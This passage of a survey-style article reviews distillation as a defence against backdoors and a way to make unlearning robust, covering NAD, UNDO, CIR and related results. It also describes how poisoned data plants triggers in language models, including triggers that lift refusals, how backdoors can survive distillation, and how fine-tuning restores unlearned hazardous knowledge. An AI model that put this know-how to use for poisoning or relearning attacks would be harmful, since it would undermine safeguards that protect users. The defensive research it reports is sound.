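# Distillation as a tool for removing backdoors and making unlearning robust

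## Distillation, backdoors and unlearning

Knowledge distillation trains one neural network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Companies use it mainly to cut costs, because a small student can keep much of a large teacher's skill and is far cheaper to run. Since about 2020, some researchers have also tried using it to remove things a network's owner does not want, such as a hidden behaviour planted by an attacker or a working knowledge of cyberweapons. If the student learns only part of what is in the teacher, it may not pick up the unwanted part.

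### Hard labels and soft probabilities

A neural network computes an output from an input using numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which measures how far the outputs are from a target. An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its usual target is a hard label, which puts all the probability on the correct class. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities replace the hard label or are combined with it in a weighted sum.

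Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the method its name and explained its appeal with a picture of a BMW. A good classifier gives such a picture a tiny chance of showing a garbage truck, yet that chance is still many times larger than the chance of a carrot. The hard label "car" contains nothing about this. With invented numbers for the three classes:

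| | Car | Garbage truck | Carrot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Teacher | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Student | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

This student and its teacher have the same loss on the hard label. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, which is 0.90 for both models, so both losses are about 0.105. The student's odd ranking of carrot above garbage truck does not affect the loss, because the hard label sets both of those classes to zero.

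The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, does register it. For each class, take the logarithm of the teacher's probability divided by the student's; then average these logarithms, weighting each class by the teacher's probability for it. With p for the teacher and q for the student:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(k) · ln[ p(k) / q(k) ], summed over the classes k

= 0.90 · ln(0.90/0.90) + 0.09 · ln(0.09/0.01) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.09)

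= 0 + 0.198 − 0.022 = 0.176

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and its value depends on their order. Here it is weighted by the teacher's probabilities, so it is largest when the student gives low probability to an answer the teacher favours. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, call this direction forward KL. Many papers use cross-entropy as the loss instead, which is equivalent for training because the two differ only by the entropy of the teacher's distribution, which the student cannot change.

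Very small probabilities barely affect the sum, so Hinton and colleagues soften the distribution first. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and the softmax formula converts the logits into probabilities. Dividing all the logits by a temperature above 1 before the conversion brings the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 2, the teacher's 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01 become roughly 0.70, 0.22 and 0.07, and the gap between truck and carrot has more effect on training.

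A language model makes this kind of prediction at each position in a text. Its classes are the tokens of its vocabulary (words or pieces of words), and it gives every token a probability of coming next. Logit distillation trains the student to match the teacher's full distribution at each position. Sequence distillation trains the student only on text that the teacher has generated, as if it were any other text. The distinction goes back to *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016), a paper on machine translation. For sequence distillation, Kim and Rush ran the teacher over the training sentences, kept the best-scoring translation that their search found for each, and trained the student on those translations. Between German and English, a single translation held on average only 1.3% of the probability that the teacher spread over all possible translations, so it captured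 little of the teacher's distribution. But because the translation is just text, a student can learn from it without access to the teacher's probabilities.

### Backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Attackers commonly create one by poisoning the training data. They pick a small share of the training pictures, paste a pattern such as a black-and-white checkerboard onto each, and change the labels to a target class, such as "airplane". The network then trains on the clean and altered pictures together, and the easiest way to fit the altered ones is to associate the checkerboard with "airplane", whatever else the picture shows. Li, Lyu and colleagues note in *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021) that even a single pixel can serve as the trigger. An owner who tests the network on ordinary pictures finds nothing wrong,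 because those pictures lack the trigger.

Language models acquire backdoors from text in the same way. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion weights from scratch and mixed poisoned documents into the data. Each contained the opening of a normal document, then a trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens. The models learned to write gibberish, a harmless and easily measured stand-in for dangerous behavior, after the trigger and normal text otherwise. At every model size, 250 poisoned documents were enough to create the backdoor and 100 were too few. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens. In other experiments, the trigger made a model switch from English to German or comply with harmful requests it would otherwise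 refuse.

Researchers describe a backdoored model by three rates:

- The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the model shows the backdoor behaviour.
- The false trigger rate is the share of inputs without the trigger on which the model shows that behaviour anyway.
- Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger.

*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) gives a typical example of a backdoored image classifier, with a clean accuracy of 92.76% and an attack success rate of 99.93%. A defence has to lower the attack success rate without also lowering clean accuracy.

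The false trigger rate matters most for language models, where the target behaviour can occur without any backdoor. De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, study triggers that switch off a model's refusal of harmful requests, and an ordinary model occasionally complies with such requests too. An attack success rate of 5% is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor if the false trigger rate is also 5%. (Usage varies: Souly and colleagues apply the name "clean accuracy" to the share of trigger-free outputs without the backdoor behaviour, which is one minus the false trigger rate.)

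### Unlearning, and what it tends to leave in the weights

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a chosen capability from a trained model while keeping the rest. Retraining from scratch on filtered data is more thorough but rarely practical for a large language model. Unlearning instead uses a forget set of examples that show the capability to remove and a retain set of examples that show the capabilities to keep. One simple method, gradient difference, adjusts the weights to raise the loss on the forget set and lower it on the retain set. Afterwards the model does badly on the forgotten subject and about as well as before on everything else.

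Showing that the capability is gone is harder. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) compare the unlearned model with an oracle, a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data (the forget set). They use a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune both models (train them a little further) on forget-set data and measure how fast the capability appears. The oracle has to learn it almost from scratch. If the unlearned model learns it much sooner, unlearning has only suppressed the capability, not removed it.

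Relearning attacks can be hard to interpret because they teach the model the same information they test for. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this problem by using facts that don't help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, fine-tuned it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the remaining fifth. For facts the model had learned in its original training, accuracy on that fifth recovered to at least 88% of its level before unlearning, with every unlearning method they tried. The fine-tuning could not have supplied those answers, so the weights must have still held them after unlearning.

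*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) shows that fine-tuning can reverse unlearning without using any of the forgotten examples. Unlearning a set of atypical airplane pictures cut an image classifier's accuracy on them to about 50%. Fine-tuning on the retain set alone brought it back to nearly 100%, while a classifier trained from scratch without those pictures stayed at 50% after the same fine-tuning. Unlearning in language models is similarly fragile. In one case in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless sentences with a grammatical structure similar to the forgotten ones restored forgotten keywords within a few updates, while sentences on the same topic restored nothing.

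A little fine-tuning can restore a capability that a model seemed to have lost, probably because unlearning works on outputs, and a small shift in the weights is often enough to change an output. The calculations behind the capability can survive nearly intact while some later step is changed, and fine-tuning then only has to reverse that change. Consistent with this explanation, Siddiqui and colleagues found that unlearned models resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved from the original ones.

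### Why a student might not inherit what is hidden

A student is trained on its teacher's outputs for the distillation inputs and does not receive the teacher's weights. If two teachers, one with a backdoor and one without, give exactly the same probabilities on every distillation input, the student's loss is the same for both, because it is a sum over those inputs. A fresh student with the same random initialization would therefore end up with identical weights whichever teacher it learned from. This means distillation cannot transfer a backdoor that does not affect the teacher's outputs on the distillation data.

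Yoshida and Fujino (2020), in *Countermeasure against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks Utilizing Knowledge Distillation*, built a defence on this reasoning. The user distils the suspect classifier on clean, unlabelled images, which do not activate the backdoor. As De Muri and colleagues point out, attackers of language models choose rare tokens as triggers so that nobody sets them off by accident, which helps the defender because rare tokens seldom appear in distillation data either. The argument extends to unlearning. A teacher with a suppressed capability no longer displays it, so the student cannot copy it from the teacher's outputs, even if it remains in the teacher's weights.

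The effect of distillation on a backdoor depends on which inputs are used. *DHBE* (2023) describes a defence for users who have no suitable data. A second network generates inputs on which the student and teacher disagree as much as possible. The student then comes to imitate the teacher over the entire input space, so it also learns the backdoor unless the method adds a restriction.

More troublingly, the teacher's soft probabilities on a clean input may carry some trace of hidden behavior or knowledge even when its visible answer is ordinary. Hinton and colleagues found a benign version of this in 2015, when they left every 3 out of the handwritten digits they used for distillation. The student still misread only 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. Most of those errors came from the student's bias term for the class 3, which was set too low, and correcting it raised the student's accuracy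 on threes to 98.6%. Everything the student had learned about 3s came from the teacher's probabilities on other digits.

A teacher's soft probabilities can help a student recover memorised labels that it could not infer from the other labels. This matters for backdoors because a trigger need share nothing with a clean picture, whereas a 3 shares strokes with a 2 or an 8. In *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, Behrens and Zdeborová (2025) trained a teacher to memorise random labels from three classes for points on a plane, so no label offered a clue to another. Students trained on the hard labels of 60% of the points scored about 30% on the rest, no better than guessing, while students trained on the teacher's soft probabilities for the same 60% scored about 50%. Temperature made a large difference. In a further experiment with small transformers, the type of network behind language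 models, some students trained at a temperature of 10 recovered every memorised item left out of their training, but at 0.1 their performance no longer depended on the teacher.

Those students were the same size as their teachers, and perfect recovery took many soft labels, so the results don't establish that backdoors leak through distillation in general. Still, a clean answer doesn't guarantee that the probabilities behind it are clean. Sequence distillation makes this kind of leak less likely because it passes on only the tokens the teacher chose.

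### Contaminated students and contaminated teachers

The literature uses the word "distillation" for two quite different arrangements, and often runs them together.

Distillation can repair a contaminated network by training it as the student of a cleaner teacher. In Neural Attention Distillation, Li and colleagues create the teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the backdoored network on a little clean data, then train the original to match the teacher's internal activity.

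Other methods use the contaminated network as the teacher and train a fresh or damaged student to copy its outputs. Yoshida and Fujino use a backdoored network as the teacher. Pang and colleagues do too, and their student is a copy of the teacher with some of its weights replaced by random ones. UNDO, a method from Lee and colleagues, adds noise to a copy of an unlearned model, then repairs the copy by distilling from the unlearned model.

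The argument about what a student can inherit applies fully only when the teacher is contaminated and the student starts from fresh weights. A contaminated student has the backdoor in its own weights from the start, and training on clean data that never activate the backdoor may do little to remove it. Damaged copies fall somewhere in between, since they keep some of the old weights to reduce the training needed.

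An experiment by Lee and colleagues shows how much a student's initial weights matter. They trained two students on the outputs of the same oracle model, using both the forget and retain sets, until both students matched it almost perfectly. The student that started from random weights later relearned the unwanted capability about as slowly as the oracle did, but the one that started from a model that already had the capability relearned it far faster.

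## Cleaning image classifiers with Neural Attention Distillation, 2020 to 2024

In 2020, Yoshida and Fujino published one of the earliest proposals to remove a backdoor by distillation. Their student performed as well as a classifier without a backdoor. *Countermeasure and Identifying Poison Data against Backdoor Attack on Neural Networks* (2020) added a way to trace the poisoned training data. The user runs the backdoored teacher and the student on the training set and looks for images that the two classify differently, since only the teacher should react to the trigger.

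Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), which Li and colleagues published in 2021, needs little clean data because it repairs the backdoored network instead of replacing it. A student that starts from random weights needs a lot of data because it must learn its whole task through distillation.

### How NAD works

NAD's teacher is a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored network, and its student is the original. Fine-tuning on a small set of pictures known to be clean weakens the copy's backdoor but usually doesn't remove it. The teacher's weights then stay fixed while the student trains on the same pictures to classify them correctly and to respond to the same parts of each picture as the teacher does.

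An attention map records which parts those are. (It has nothing to do with the attention layers of a language model.) Each layer of an image network outputs a stack of grids called channels. Every number in a channel, an activation, measures how strongly some feature appears at that position in the picture. To make the map, NAD squares the activations and adds them up across the channels:

A(F) = Σ |Fᵢ|², summed over the channels i

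The result is a single grid with high values where the layer responds strongly. When a backdoored network receives an image containing the trigger, the high values cluster around the trigger.

NAD then scales the teacher's map and the student's map to length 1 and measures the distance between them:

d = ‖ A(teacher) / ‖A(teacher)‖ − A(student) / ‖A(student)‖ ‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the length of a vector, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. If a map has only two positions, the teacher's map might be (3, 4) and the student's (0, 5). Both have length 5, and dividing each by its length gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The difference is (0.6, −0.2), which has length √0.40, or about 0.63. Doubling all the student's activations would turn its map into (0, 20) but leave the distance at 0.63, because the distance depends only on the relative pattern.

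The student's total loss, averaged over the clean pictures, is:

L = cross-entropy with the correct labels + w · Σ d, summed over the chosen layers

The distillation weight, w, sets how much the attention maps count in training. A higher w removes more of the backdoor but eventually damages the classifier. At w = 50,000, the network lost more than 50% of its clean accuracy. Li and colleagues chose a different w for each attack. A real defender could not choose w by watching the attack success rate, because measuring it requires knowing the trigger. Li and colleagues recommend raising w until clean accuracy drops to the lowest acceptable level.

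### The original experiments

Li and colleagues tested NAD against six attacks, using a small WideResNet, a common type of image classifier. Five of the attacks were on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and the sixth, Refool, was on GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs. They gave every defence the same clean data, equal to 5% of the training set.

The table compares NAD with three other defences by the attack success rate, in per cent, that remained after each. Plain fine-tuning continues training the backdoored network on the clean data. Fine-pruning first removes neurons that contribute little on clean pictures, then fine-tunes. Mode connectivity repair trains a continuous path of networks between two copies of the backdoored network and picks one partway along it.

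| Attack | Trigger | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | Mode connectivity repair | NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Checkerboard in a corner | 100 | 17.18 | 99.73 | 4.65 | 4.77 |
| Trojan | Small square | 100 | 71.76 | 41.00 | 41.25 | 19.63 |
| Blend | Noise over the whole picture | 99.97 | 36.60 | 93.62 | 64.33 | 4.04 |
| Clean-label | Small grid, with the poisoned pictures correctly labelled | 99.21 | 75.08 | 29.88 | 32.95 | 9.18 |
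| SIG | Wavy stripes | 99.91 | 9.18 | 74.26 | 1.62 | 2.52 |
| Refool | Reflection | 95.16 | 14.38 | 63.49 | 8.76 | 3.18 |
| Average | | 99.04 | 37.36 | 67.00 | 25.59 | 7.22 |

NAD also reduced clean accuracy the least, by 2.66 points on average. Its weakest result was against Trojan, where about one triggered picture in five still fooled the network. Li and colleagues suspect that the choice of classifier hurt fine-pruning, because the last layer of this WideResNet has so few neurons that the same ones serve both the backdoor and the ordinary task.

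NAD worked much better with more clean data. With 1% of the training set instead of 5%, the average attack success rate was still 35.93% after NAD, and clean accuracy fell by 4.69 points. With 20%, the attack success rate fell close to zero.

Li and colleagues also tested NAD against a trigger designed to evade it. They placed the trigger in the middle of the image, where a clean network's attention is already concentrated, so that it would barely change the attention map. Against the strongest version of this trigger, the attack success rate was 90.77% after fine-tuning and 5.83% after NAD.

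Results with other pairings of teacher and student depended heavily on the teacher. When the backdoored original taught the fine-tuned copy, the attack success rate fell only slightly. When both teacher and student were fine-tuned copies, it fell sharply. A teacher trained from scratch on the 5% of clean data, without exposure to the trigger, lowered the average attack success rate by more than 80% and worked better than the usual teacher against Trojan. But it was a poor classifier, and its student lost much more clean accuracy. Against BadNets, students of five such teachers with different architectures had attack success rates of 2.95% to 4.68% and clean accuracies of 74.53% to 79.07%, compared with a clean accuracy of 81.17% under the usual teacher.

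### Why a half-cleaned teacher can help

Fine-tuning alone left an average attack success rate of 37.36%, so a teacher made by fine-tuning still has much of the backdoor, but its student ends up with far less of it. Li and colleagues explain that fine-tuning weakens the network's response to the trigger and strengthens the neurons that respond to ordinary content. The student changes in this way as it trains on clean pictures, and matching the attention maps makes it more like the teacher, which has already changed. Squaring the activations gives the strongest responses more weight, which they think lets the effect build up.

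The attention maps seem to be essential. When Li and colleagues matched the raw activations channel by channel instead, the attack success rate for BadNets stayed at 98.44%, compared with 3.81% with attention maps. They reason that the neurons behind a backdoor hardly respond to clean pictures, so matching individual channels does little to change them, but a map that combines all the channels can correct these neurons even when they are inactive.

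That last step is doubtful. The derivative of a squared activation is twice the activation, so a neuron with an activation of zero receives no correction from the map. The explanation can work only if the neuron responds at least weakly to clean pictures, or if changes to earlier layers affect it.

NAD also works only if the student stops imitating its teacher early enough. Over 20 epochs (passes through the clean data), the student began to overfit to the partly cleaned teacher. Li and colleagues avoided this by stopping once accuracy on held-out pictures levelled off, at around the fifth epoch. Repeating the whole procedure up to five times brought no further improvement and sometimes raised the attack success rate by about 2 points.

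NAD's student has the backdoor from the start, so support for the method comes from measured results rather than from the argument about what a student can inherit.

### Later comparisons

Those results proved hard to reproduce. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticised NAD for comparing each student attention map only with the teacher's map at the same layer. Their method, ARGD, compares each student map with all of the teacher's maps, giving more weight to the most closely related ones. It also trains the student to match the distances between the teacher's maps at different layers.

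They repeated the six attacks on CIFAR-10 with the same type of WideResNet and 5% clean data:

| | Average attack success rate | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 87.53% | 81.66% |
| Fine-tuning | 6.29% | 79.31% |
| NAD | 5.70% | 79.04% |
| ARGD | 2.41% | 80.38% |

ARGD came out ahead, but the fine-tuning result is more surprising. NAD had led fine-tuning by 30 points in the original experiments, and now led by only 0.6. One possible reason is that Xia and colleagues gave the fine-tuning baseline ten extra epochs, starting from the network that served as the teacher. Some of their backdoors were also weaker before any defence, and the clean-label attack succeeded only 45.94% of the time. With 1% clean data, NAD's clean accuracy dropped to 64.06%, while fine-tuning kept 76.04% and had only a slightly higher attack success rate (7.78% against 6.38%).

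In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested NAD on a larger network, using the standard BackdoorBench set-up and 5% clean data. Over seven attacks on CIFAR-10, NAD lowered the average attack success rate from 98.26% to 29.04%. The rate fell below 6% for four of the attacks but was still 47.64%, 70.77% and 75.47% for the other three. Four newer defences, all modified forms of fine-tuning, lowered the average to between 2.09% and 6.80% in the same test.

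### Backdoors that pass through distillation

Yoshida and Fujino's defence, which distils a backdoored teacher into a new student, assumes that the teacher's outputs on clean pictures contain no information about the backdoor. But Ge and colleagues showed in *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) that an attacker who expects distillation can prepare a teacher whose backdoor survives it. Such a backdoor must affect the teacher's outputs on the distillation data, even if the teacher still classifies every picture correctly.

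Ordinary backdoors can also pass from teacher to student when the user has no real data. *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (2023) compares distillation on clean training pictures with data-free methods, which use synthetic or unrelated pictures, across ten attacks. The data-free methods can transfer the backdoor even without poisoned pictures, probably because artificial inputs sometimes activate it by accident, which clean photographs rarely do.

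Distillation can give a student a backdoor that its teacher lacks. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025) showed this in *How to Backdoor the Knowledge Distillation* by poisoning only the distillation data and using a clean teacher. A defender who uses distillation therefore has to trust the data as well as the teacher.

### Do cleaned classifiers regain their backdoors?

A defence that lowers the attack success rate may have removed the backdoor or only suppressed it. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) tested which had happened in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, much as a relearning attack tests unlearning. They took classifiers cleaned by five recent defences and retrained them for five epochs on a small set of mostly clean pictures. In the CIFAR-10 tests, the set had 1,000 pictures, at most ten of which contained the trigger.

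In the main CIFAR-10 test, the cleaned classifiers started with attack success rates below 6%. After retraining on a few poisoned pictures, the rates ranged from 54.93% to 100%, and reached 100% for all five defences against BadNets. A classifier that had never had a backdoor stayed at or below 8.12% after the same retraining. The poisoned pictures were therefore not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch, so the cleaned classifiers must have kept most of it.

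Cleaning did last when Min and colleagues fine-tuned the network on correctly labelled pictures containing the real trigger, and the attack success rate stayed below 5% after retraining. Defenders rarely know the trigger, so this method is more a reference point than a usable defence.

To see why it lasted, they mixed the weights of cleaned and backdoored networks in varying proportions. With the five ordinary defences, the backdoor began to return well before the mixture reached the backdoored network, whereas with the reference method it stayed inactive until the backdoored network made up more than 80% of the mixture. This agrees with Siddiqui and colleagues' finding that unlearned models resisted relearning better the further their weights had moved.

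Min and colleagues used this finding to build a defence that uses an estimate of the trigger to push the weights further from the backdoored ones. After retraining, the average attack success rate was 4.55% in the main CIFAR-10 test and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, a harder dataset with 200 classes.

NAD was not among the five defences tested, but it probably has the same weakness because it also starts from the backdoored weights and trains for only a few epochs.

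Zhu and colleagues did include NAD in a different test, which slightly alters the trigger without changing the cleaned network. The average attack success rate against NAD rose from 29.04% to 97.16% when the attacker could see the network's weights, and to 54.04% when the attacker could only submit pictures and read the scores. These figures overstate how much of the backdoor remained, because an altered trigger can also fool a network that never had a backdoor. When the attacker could see the weights, the attack succeeded 85.00% of the time on CIFAR-10 classifiers that had never been backdoored, compared with 93.92% on classifiers cleaned by the six defences in the study.

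Measurements inside the networks provide better evidence. Zhu and colleagues identified the neurons most involved in each backdoor and compared their responses to images containing the trigger before and after the network was cleaned. The responses generally remained very similar, even where the attack success rate had dropped almost to zero.

### Where image defences stand now

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments. NAD did comparatively well on small images. It was among the best defences on MNIST, which contains handwritten digits, and gave the best overall results on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. On CIFAR-100, however, attacks still succeeded 20.5% to 33.2% of the time on average, depending on how much of the training data the attacker had poisoned.

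On ImageNet-1K, which has over a million pictures in 1,000 classes, NAD ruined the classifier's clean accuracy. Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings, which probably hurt NAD's results because the right distillation weight varies from case to case. But several other defences also ruined clean accuracy on ImageNet-1K, and most of the rest left the backdoor working.

Such problems are easy to miss because over 73% of the defences in the review were evaluated on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% of the papers used ImageNet-1K. Small differences between defences may also be unreliable, because when Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times, the attack success rate varied widely for more than half of the defences.

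Meta-Sift was the only defence that worked consistently on ImageNet-1K, keeping clean accuracy at roughly 66% to 80% and the attack success rate at or below 1%. It screens data before training begins, so it cannot help someone who has downloaded a trained network without access to its training data.

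## Distilling an unlearned language model so that it resists relearning, 2025

In June 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed distilling an unlearned language model into a new one, much as Yoshida and Fujino had proposed for backdoored classifiers. They first tested whether better unlearning could make distillation unnecessary.

### Matching an oracle

Unlearning usually tries to make a model's outputs resemble those of an oracle, a model that never had the unwanted data. Lee and colleagues tested the best case for this approach by using a real oracle. They trained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and an oracle of the same size on the English alone. They then distilled the oracle into the bilingual model, using text in both languages, until the KL divergence between the two was close to zero. For comparison, they also distilled the oracle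 into a network with random weights.

A parallel experiment, using models with 300 million weights, aimed to remove the ability to multiply and divide. The original model learned all four arithmetic operations from equations and short word problems, while its oracle was trained only on addition and subtraction.

To test relearning, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the unwanted subject for 500 steps, or about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic. They repeated this at ten learning rates, which set how far each step moves the weights, and at each point counted the rate that worked best for the attacker. On both tasks, only the student that started from random weights relearned about as slowly as the oracle.

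Both students matched the oracle almost exactly, even on Korean text, so testing their outputs would not have revealed which one still had the capability. More accurate unlearning is therefore unlikely to solve the problem if it only adjusts outputs.

### Unlearn-and-Distill

A developer with an oracle would have no need for unlearning. The practical version, Unlearn-and-Distill, uses an ordinary unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues tried three ways of making one:

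- GradDiff is the gradient difference method described earlier.
- MaxEnt (maximising entropy) pushes the model towards giving every token the same probability on the forget set, while preserving its performance on the retain set.
- RMU (representation misdirection for unlearning) pushes the model's internal activations in a random direction on the forget set and keeps them close to the original on the retain set.

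MaxEnt raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, while its loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. Guessing uniformly among the roughly 256,000 tokens in the vocabulary would give a loss of about 12.45, so the model showed almost no remaining ability to predict Korean text.

Lee and colleagues then distilled each unlearned model into a randomly initialised student of the same design, using the original training data, including the Korean half. On Korean text, the MaxEnt teacher gave nearly equal probabilities to all tokens, and the student learned to do the same. The Korean text could safely stay in the distillation data because unlearning had already changed the teacher's response to it. A backdoored teacher is a harder case, since it still responds to its trigger, which the defender usually doesn't know.

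Distillation slowed relearning for all three methods on both tasks, and some students came close to the oracle. RMU gave the weakest result on arithmetic. The original model solved 87.5% of the addition and subtraction problems, which the student was meant to learn, and 86.75% of the multiplication and division problems, which it was not. These figures fell to about 80% and 1.3% after MaxEnt, and to 62% and 6.8% after RMU, so the RMU model was a worse teacher on both counts. Lee and colleagues conclude that the benefit of distillation can depend on how well the teacher has been unlearned.

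Unlearn-and-Distill saves little computation compared with retraining on filtered data, because the student trains from scratch. It does save labelling. Filtering requires someone to sort the whole training set, whereas unlearning used labels for less than 0.01% of it. For a company that already distils its models, the only extra step is the unlearning.

### UNDO: damaging the copy

UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs) reduces the cost by starting from a damaged copy of the unlearned model. Each weight θ in the copy becomes

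(1 − α)θ + αβN

where N is a random number of the kind used to initialise a new network. The noise fraction α sets how far the old weight shrinks, and with the noise scale β it sets how much noise replaces it. For a weight of 0.5, with α = 0.6, β = 0.1 and N = 0.2:

0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 + 0.012 = 0.212

Almost all the damage here comes from shrinking the weights. At α = 0 the copy is unchanged, and when α and β are both 1 it is a new random network, so UNDO is identical to Unlearn-and-Distill.

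The undamaged unlearned model is then distilled into the copy. Training stops when the copy reaches 95% of that model's performance on the retain set, or after one pass through the original training data.

Lee and colleagues varied α from 0.1 to 0.8, using MaxEnt for the unlearning. They scored robustness on a scale from 0, for the model with unlearning alone, to 1, for a model retrained on filtered data. A higher α made the model more robust but required more training to repair the damage. For language, the relationship was roughly linear, with a noticeable gain at α = 0.2. For arithmetic, a meaningful gain required an α of at least 0.55. At α = 0.6, repair took about 35% of the original training data for language and 20% for arithmetic. The noise scale mattered much less than α.

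Lee and colleagues report that UNDO, at its strongest setting, matches the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data. It uses 60–80% of the computation that retraining needs and requires labels for only 0.01% of the data.

They also compared UNDO at α = 0.6 with two other methods designed to resist relearning. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights that can change slightly without altering the outputs much, so that a little fine-tuning has less effect. RepNoise adds noise to the model's internal representations of the unwanted subject. Both lost much of their effect under stronger attacks, while UNDO resisted relearning better after both 40 and 500 steps. However, UNDO used far more computation than either, and the comparison did not adjust for this.

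### The test on Gemma-2-2B

Korean and multiplication are convenient stand-ins because researchers can separate them cleanly from the rest of the training data. For a more realistic test, Lee and colleagues used Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about 2 billion weights, and the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark, which uses multiple-choice questions to test knowledge related to biological weapons and cyberattacks. They checked what the model retained with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

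They set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter and adds no noise. Distillation used 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the 2 trillion in Gemma's original training. They attacked the resulting models by fine-tuning them on several mixtures of data and formats, sometimes after shrinking the weights slightly. RepNoise was much more vulnerable when the weights were shrunk first.

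UNDO slowed relearning of both subjects, whether the teacher came from MaxEnt or RMU. But the repair was incomplete, and got worse with more damage:

| Noise fraction α | MMLU accuracy after distillation |
|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 0.55 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 |

MMLU questions have four options, so an accuracy of 0.25 is no better than guessing. The value of α that had worked well in the small models left Gemma with no measurable general knowledge. With α at 0.25, UNDO balanced robustness and general performance about as well as SAM and RepNoise did, but it no longer had the clear lead it had shown in the small models.

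Lee and colleagues think the cause was too little distillation. They lacked the computing power for more and didn't have Gemma's original training data, but they expect that AI companies would have both. Their explanation is plausible, since the small models were distilled on a far larger share of their training data than Gemma was, but nobody has tested it on Gemma. If Gemma needed the same 20–35% of its training data, repair at α = 0.6 would take 400 to 700 billion tokens, more than a thousand times what they used. UNDO appears to have no published replication and no test on a larger model.

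### Does robust unlearning have to be expensive?

Bruce Lee, the paper's first author, argues in a later post, *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, that what people recognise as a single capability has no separate place in the network. In his view, training produces weights that are useful for prediction, and the same weights support many abilities at once, so removing one capability means rebuilding much of the structure it shares with everything else. He suspects that no method will both use little compute and withstand a determined attacker, though suppressing a capability with little compute may be enough against a weaker one.

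Lee says that robust unlearning requires enough damage to the weights, but that this damage alone does not guarantee it. The amount needed probably depends on the model's size, its training and the capability being removed. After damaging the weights, a developer would still have to restore the wanted abilities and test the result with relearning attacks.

The alternative he favours is to plan for removal before training. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes one such method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to designated weights that the developer can later remove. The resulting models resisted adversarial fine-tuning, but training them was somewhat less efficient. Filtering also does better than RMU at larger sizes. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens to restore the capability of a model with 1.8 billion weights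 when the unwanted tokens had been removed before training as when RMU had been used. *DETER* (2026) combined filtering with active suppression throughout training. In models of up to a billion weights, this more than doubled the fine-tuning needed to recover medical knowledge, compared with filtering alone or RMU.

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) reach almost the opposite conclusion from Lee. They argue that unlearning is fragile because it damages the model. A model can become less likely to name Paris as France's capital by forgetting that fact, or by losing some of its grasp of what a capital is. In the second case, fine-tuning on other facts repairs the general concept and makes "Paris" a likely answer again. In 50 unlearning runs, the unlearning that happened before general performance had worsened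 by 0.1% survived a later attack, while unlearning after that point was usually reversible.

CIR therefore finds the directions in the model's internal activity that are common to many texts, removes them, and computes each weight update from what remains. Sondej and Yang report that on Llama-3.1-8B, CIR's lasting reduction in hazardous knowledge was more than 30 times that of the best competing method they tested, and that it took under three GPU-seconds per fact.

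Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, tested CIR on the same model and added a method of their own, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU). In their analysis, unlearning mostly changes the directions in which the model's activity varies most, and relearning restores those first. They estimate the share of a change that an attack reverses as

1 − exp(−c · σ² · T)

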